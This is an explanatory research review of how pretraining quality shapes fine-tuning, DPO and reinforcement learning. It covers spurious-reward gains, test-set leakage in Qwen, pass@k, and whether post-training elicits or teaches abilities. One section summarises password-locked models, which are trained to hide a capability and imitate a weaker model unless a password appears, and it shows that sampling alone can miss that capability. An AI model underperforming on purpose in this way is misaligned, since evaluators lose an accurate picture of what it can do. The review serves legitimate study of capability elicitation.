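*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) analyses why training that rewards only final answers depends on what pretraining covered. In its setting, a small transformer receives input-output pairs and has to infer the hidden weights that connect them. Inputs vary along many directions, and pretraining may cover some well and others poorly.

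The model refines its estimate over $k$ steps. With long prompts, and with $s$ for the variance of the pretraining inputs along a direction and $\delta$ for the additional variance in the new task, the error left at the end is approximately

$$\left(-\frac{\delta}{s}\right)^k \times \text{the correct weight}$$

If $s = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, each step halves the error, and three steps reduce it to an eighth. If $s = 0.1$, each step multiplies the error by 10, and three steps make it a thousand times the correct weight. Longer reasoning then makes the answer worse. Training on the final answer alone also becomes unstable, because a tiny change in the model produces an enormous change in the result. A balanced pretraining set avoids both problems by covering every direction adequately.

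SFT handles poor coverage better because it corrects every intermediate step. According to the theory, the SFT data should be a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model. If the data also overlaps with what the model already does well, adding more can eventually erase useful pretraining and increase error. Javanmard and colleagues saw this increase in a small GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million weights.

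The theory explains how pretraining can create an ability that later training brings out, but not how a model can exceed the quality of its training examples. The SFT examples in the theory are exactly correct, so a model can't improve on them. The theory also models reinforcement learning as regression on the correct final answer, without sampling or rewards, and doesn't cover preference pairs.

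### The comparison that would test the argument

None of these experiments varies the quality of the pretraining text and then compares the trained model's responses with the preferred ones. They report benchmark scores, so they show that pretraining improves the final model but not whether its responses are better than those in its fine-tuning data. The weak-to-strong experiment with snapshots of Pythia and OLMo came closer by comparing each student with its supervisor, but it varied the amount of pretraining rather than the quality of the text, and it tested only how well the models judged responses.

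A direct test would be to pretrain two base models on the same amount of text and range of topics, but include the best text on some subject for only one, then train both with DPO on the same pairs. A judge would compare their answers with the preferred responses before and after DPO. If only the model with the best text beat the preferred responses after DPO, this would be good evidence for the pretraining argument. If both did, the difference between the paired responses would be enough to produce the improvement without better text. Running the same test with SFT would show whether imitation alone can make a model write like the better authors in its pretraining data.

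### Rewards that carry no information

The strongest sign that a model's pretraining can matter more than its training signal comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with reinforcement learning, but replaced the reward for correct answers with meaningless or misleading ones. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

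| What the reward depended on | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are better, so it can't have taught the model mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO limits, or clips, the relative change in a token's probability in one round of updates. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random updates can therefore favour tokens that were already probable. In Qwen, they favoured reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

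On this account, the algorithm acts somewhat like a lower sampling temperature. It strengthens the model's most common approach, which helps if that approach is better than the others. This weakens the claim that a model always needs a signal about quality to surpass its data, though the result then depends on luck. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2, which improved little or got worse.

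### Leaked test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete the text exactly and answer the problem correctly. As a control, they used a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen models.

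| Model | MATH-500: completed | MATH-500: answered | LiveMathBench: completed | LiveMathBench: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill alone doesn't let a model reproduce the missing 40% of a question word for word, so Qwen must have seen many of these problems in pretraining, probably with their solutions. The claim that pretraining contains better answers is then true but unhelpful, since the model may be recalling the answer to the test question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea into the hypothesis that meaningless rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

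Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that the official chat template, the fixed wording placed around each question, considerably lowered the base model's MATH-500 score. Much of the model's apparent improvement only restored the score it could already reach without the template.

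They conclude that leakage, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains. The evidence for leakage is very strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't fully rule out other causes. Long calculations with awkward fractions are unlike competition problems, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

Later research has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its experiments on the ground that its training questions come from sources Qwen's developers don't list among their own. This doesn't remove the concern about leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival explanation based on model strength. On this explanation, the clipping effect is too small to matter, and models outside the Qwen family gain too.

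*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a snapshot of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens in place of the question. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to one model family. The training included no actual problems and no information about correctness, so most of what the model needed must have come from earlier training. That could be a way of reasoning, a habit of stating the answer in the expected format, or remembered answers.

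DPO has no clipping step, so these results don't transfer to it directly. The nearest offline equivalent is training on pairs whose labels are unrelated to quality. Such pairs had almost no effect in the bold-section experiment, but *Decomposing the Delta* reports a small gain even from preferring wrong answers to right ones. If that gain is real, researchers would still need to check it on problems written after the student's pretraining before attributing it to anything in the pairs.

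## Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it

When random rewards improve a model's scores, they must be bringing out an ability it already had. Bringing out an existing ability through training or prompting, rather than teaching a new one, is called elicitation. If weak preference pairs work this way, it is less puzzling that a student can surpass the preferred responses it was trained on. The responses only have to show what kind of answer to give, and the student's own ability determines how good the answer is.

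This explanation requires the student to have had the ability before training on the pairs, whether it came from expert text in pretraining, from midtraining or from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Researchers mean several different things by "having" an ability.

### Three tests for an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to perform well on representative inputs. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

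Other researchers look at what a model manages in many attempts, or at how quickly it learns. Together these give three tests:

- Prompting: the model does the task reliably with some reasonable prompt.
- Sampling: the model does the task in at least one of many attempts.
- Light training: the model does the task reliably after training on very little data.

Applying the three tests requires deciding beforehand what score counts as success and how many prompts, samples or examples to allow. Training then elicits an ability if the model could already pass at least one, and teaches it if the model would have failed all three.

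A fair test of whether light fine-tuning uncovers an ability must use training examples that don't contain the answers to the test questions. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after the period its pretraining data covers. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about them correctly. After fine-tuning on those same questions and their answers, it scored 65%. The model could learn new facts from only a hundred examples because the examples contained those facts.

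### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden ability was known in advance. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

The experiments used four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test. On the three tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one domain often recovered performance in other domains too, even when each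 domain had its own password.

Weaker demonstrations recovered only part of the ability. After training on answers from Llama-7B, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but worse than when given the password, and adding more of these answers did not close the gap. This resembles weak-to-strong generalization. As a check, the researchers also trained the locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating. To their surprise, this slightly raised the share of correct answers on two of the four tasks.

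They also tried to recover the ability without demonstrations. The locked model wrote its own answers, and they used an automatic score to select the better ones for further training. Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO recovered most of the performance on code and bug explanations. Both methods did worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so poor at it that the locked model rarely wrote a correct solution for training to reinforce. Training failed entirely when the locked model output random tokens by default.

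The three tests therefore give different results for the locked mathematics model. The password brings out its ability, and one demonstration recovers most of it, but sampling without the password rarely produces a correct solution. Someone who relied on sampling would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

An ordinary model's hidden abilities are probably harder to bring out than the locked model's, because the researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the locked model. In a toy task with very small networks, a model locked from the start of its training took two to four times as much data to unlock as one locked by later fine-tuning.

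### LIMA and the elicitation view

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to the work of Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain most of their speed from a year of adjustments. He notes that the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. However, his definition of post-training includes midtraining, which can add new material, so a gain like this may not all come from elicitation.

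Lambert traces the idea to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that later training.

They therefore fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 prompts and responses. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models:

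| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright on 57% of prompts. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

LIMA shows that a few good examples can be enough, but not that weak ones can. Zhou and colleagues had chosen their examples for quality, and that quality affected the model. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers without their usual filters, its helpfulness score fell by half a point on a six-point scale.

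*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports the hypothesis that fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability. Given a few examples and rough hints about the content of the response, base models without fine-tuning produced responses as similar to those of aligned models as aligned models' responses are to one another. But a hint about content may supply part of what the model is supposed to know already, much as the dictionary does.

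### Reasoning that keeps improving with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues challenged the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that combine two facts. Scores followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 10, every tenfold increase in examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26, and a model that scored 40% with 1,000 examples would score 50% with 10,000.

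They also had GPT-4o classify the errors in mathematics and in the two-fact questions. Most of the improvement in format came from the first hundred examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Learning the format therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain.

In another comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B either on LIMA's 1,000 examples or on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o also judged which model's answers were better:

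| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (two-fact questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, because its answers read more like a chatbot's. This weakens LIMA's evidence, which consisted mostly of such preferences.

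Rising scores don't show whether fine-tuning taught the models to reason. A base model that already solved a problem once in twenty attempts might need thousands of examples to solve it every time. Lambert adds that most of the gain comes early in training, which also fits a power law with a small exponent. The news events are clearer evidence of teaching. The researchers asked questions that combined an event with another fact, such as who the father of 2023's most-streamed Spotify artist is. Fine-tuning on the events, but not on the combined questions, raised the base model's score on these questions from 12% to 37%. The model had therefore learned new facts and could use some of them.

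Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills and rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that it is a matter of style. He also notes that it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This may be good advice for developers, but the assumption isn't evidence that post-training only elicits existing abilities.

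### How much information the adaptation adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that performs a task to a required standard, given a model's weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

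Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The program might contain compressed training examples, changes to some of the weights, or a prompt, so the same measure applies to all three ways of adapting a model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a given level of performance, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, the researchers adapted models of 3 to 32 billion weights to perform strongly with programs of only 151 kilobytes. For pretrained checkpoints, however, reaching full performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. One gigabyte is about 7% of the size of a 7-billion-weight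 model stored at two bytes per weight, and an adaptation that large is hard to call superficial.

This definition answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, because it doesn't require scores to level off after a few examples. But it counts only the finished program, not the data or computation needed to find it. A short program can also contain new facts. If each of the 100 news events takes 150 characters, they all fit in 15 kilobytes, a tenth of the space that sufficed for some tasks. A short program therefore shows that the adaptation added little information, but not that the model already had the ability.

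### Training on the model's own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and removed outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label examples and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. On GSM8K, for instance, the model labels proposed solutions as true or false.

The method looks for a set of labels that fit together. With $D$ for the labelled set, it maximises

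$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is −0.42. If it can only guess, with probabilities of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true.

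The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, assigns it the most probable label under the model given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises $U$. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers $U$, but this becomes rarer as the search goes on.

Llama models then had these accuracies after fine-tuning:

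| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting false claims (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgements. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time.

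Since the labels came from the model, it can't have learned from them what makes a solution correct. Yet with a carefully optimised prompt and no examples, the models often did no better than chance on the first three tasks, so a simple prompting test would not have revealed the ability. Tolerance of wrong labels doesn't explain the result either, because Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate labels with random errors worked less well than the model's own.

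The researchers could not check whether Llama's pretraining data included these public benchmarks, but they got a similar result on private data. They used Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

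ICM did no better than chance on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible for it. They counted any poem with the word "sun" as better than one without it, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. A large language model can surely find the word "sun", but nothing indicated to it that the word mattered. Preference pairs could indicate this, even if every poem in them were bad.

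*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the successes in terms of compression. Labels that are jointly probable under a pretrained model have a short description under that model, and preferring such labels protects against overfitting. On this account, the sun labels fail because the model's concept of a good poem does not make them any shorter to describe than random labels.

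### Pass@k and the limits of reinforcement learning

Researchers usually run the sampling test with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of them 5% of the time. Afterwards, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

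| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Training made the model nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but the earlier version can solve more of the test given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They studied reinforcement learning that rewards answers marked correct by an automatic check. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their base models scored higher when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered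 pass@256.

On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and does not give them new ways of reasoning.

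Luck can inflate pass@k, since a model may reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, uniform guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in coding, where guesses almost never pass a full set of tests. Leaked test problems are another concern in mathematics, because many of the base models they tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

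ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, argue that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. The experiments with computer-generated word problems, described in the previous section, suggest how both sides could be right. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 there on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not on problems of the same difficulty. Yue and colleagues may have tested mostly on problems that pretraining had already covered.

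Pass@k can rise without the model learning a new skill. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem about once in 7,500 attempts, and pass@128 is under 2%. If training makes each step 95% reliable, the model solves the problem 13% of the time and pass@128 is almost 100%. This gain comes from making the model more reliable at steps it could already do most of the time.

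### What this means for offline preference training

If neither generator can solve a type of problem, the pairs contain no solution to learn from, and offline training doesn't reward the student for finding one. Any gain on those problems must then come from abilities the student already had, including steps it now does more reliably.

Offline training can still teach a model new abilities when the generator is stronger than the model being trained. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It scored higher than the original model at every value of $k$, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. Preference pairs from a strong generator, such as Qwen3 32B in the Olmo 3 recipe, could therefore both teach and elicit abilities. Pairs from a much weaker generator, such as s1-7B, are a better test of elicitation.

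The simplest version of the elicitation explanation, in which weak responses show the student what to do, doesn't fit the delta learning experiments well. Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Nemotron-8B could already answer questions. If the responses only had to make the task clear, SFT on the preferred ones should also have worked, but it often made students worse. In these experiments, the difference between the preferred and rejected responses must be what brings the ability out.

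The password experiments support the same conclusion. SFT on mediocre demonstrations stalled below the model's true level, but SFT combined with reinforcement learning often produced high accuracy, in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations gave the model a reasonable starting point, and comparing its answers improved it further. Raghavendra, summarising more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, gives a similar reason for doing SFT before preference training. Each preference example carries a weaker signal, and a model that has already learned the style can use that signal to improve its accuracy.

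### What would count against elicitation

A fair criticism of elicitation is that it can explain any result after the fact, whereas a useful explanation must rule some results out. If a student improves, we can say the training brought out a hidden ability, and if it gets worse, we can say the training brought out the wrong behaviour.

If fine-tuning elicits an ability the student already has, the student's final level should depend mainly on that ability. It would count against elicitation if two students with very different pass@k scores trained on the same weak pairs and ended up equally good, because the pairs would then be determining their final level. Geng and colleagues' results give some support to elicitation, since improving the generator beyond the student's own level brought little further benefit.

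Elicitation also predicts that the content of the responses matters little, as long as the preferred response in each pair is better than the rejected one. One could test this by comparing training on weak pairs with training on pairs of the student's own responses, labelled by the student using a method like ICM. If the weak pairs worked much better, the student was probably learning something from the generators' text. The prediction would also fail if adding pairs on new subjects kept improving the student on those subjects but not on others.

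The most direct evidence against elicitation would be a student that learned to solve problems it had shown no sign of being able to solve. The problems would have to be newer than all of its training data and too hard for both generators. Before training the student on the pairs, researchers would try the best prompts they could find, draw thousands of samples, and fine-tune a copy of it on a few good solutions to unrelated problems. Failure in sampling would not be enough by itself, because a thousand failed attempts show only that the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 0.3%, and the locked mathematics model failed such a test despite having the ability. If the student failed all three tests but solved the problems after DPO, elicitation would be a poor explanation.

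The delta learning experiments mostly compare average scores, which can't distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of an old one. Measuring pass@k before and after DPO on the same weak pairs would be an easy first step. If pass@1 rose while pass@1,000 stayed the same, DPO would have made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. If both rose, researchers would need to check whether the student had learned a new method or was only making fewer mistakes at each step.
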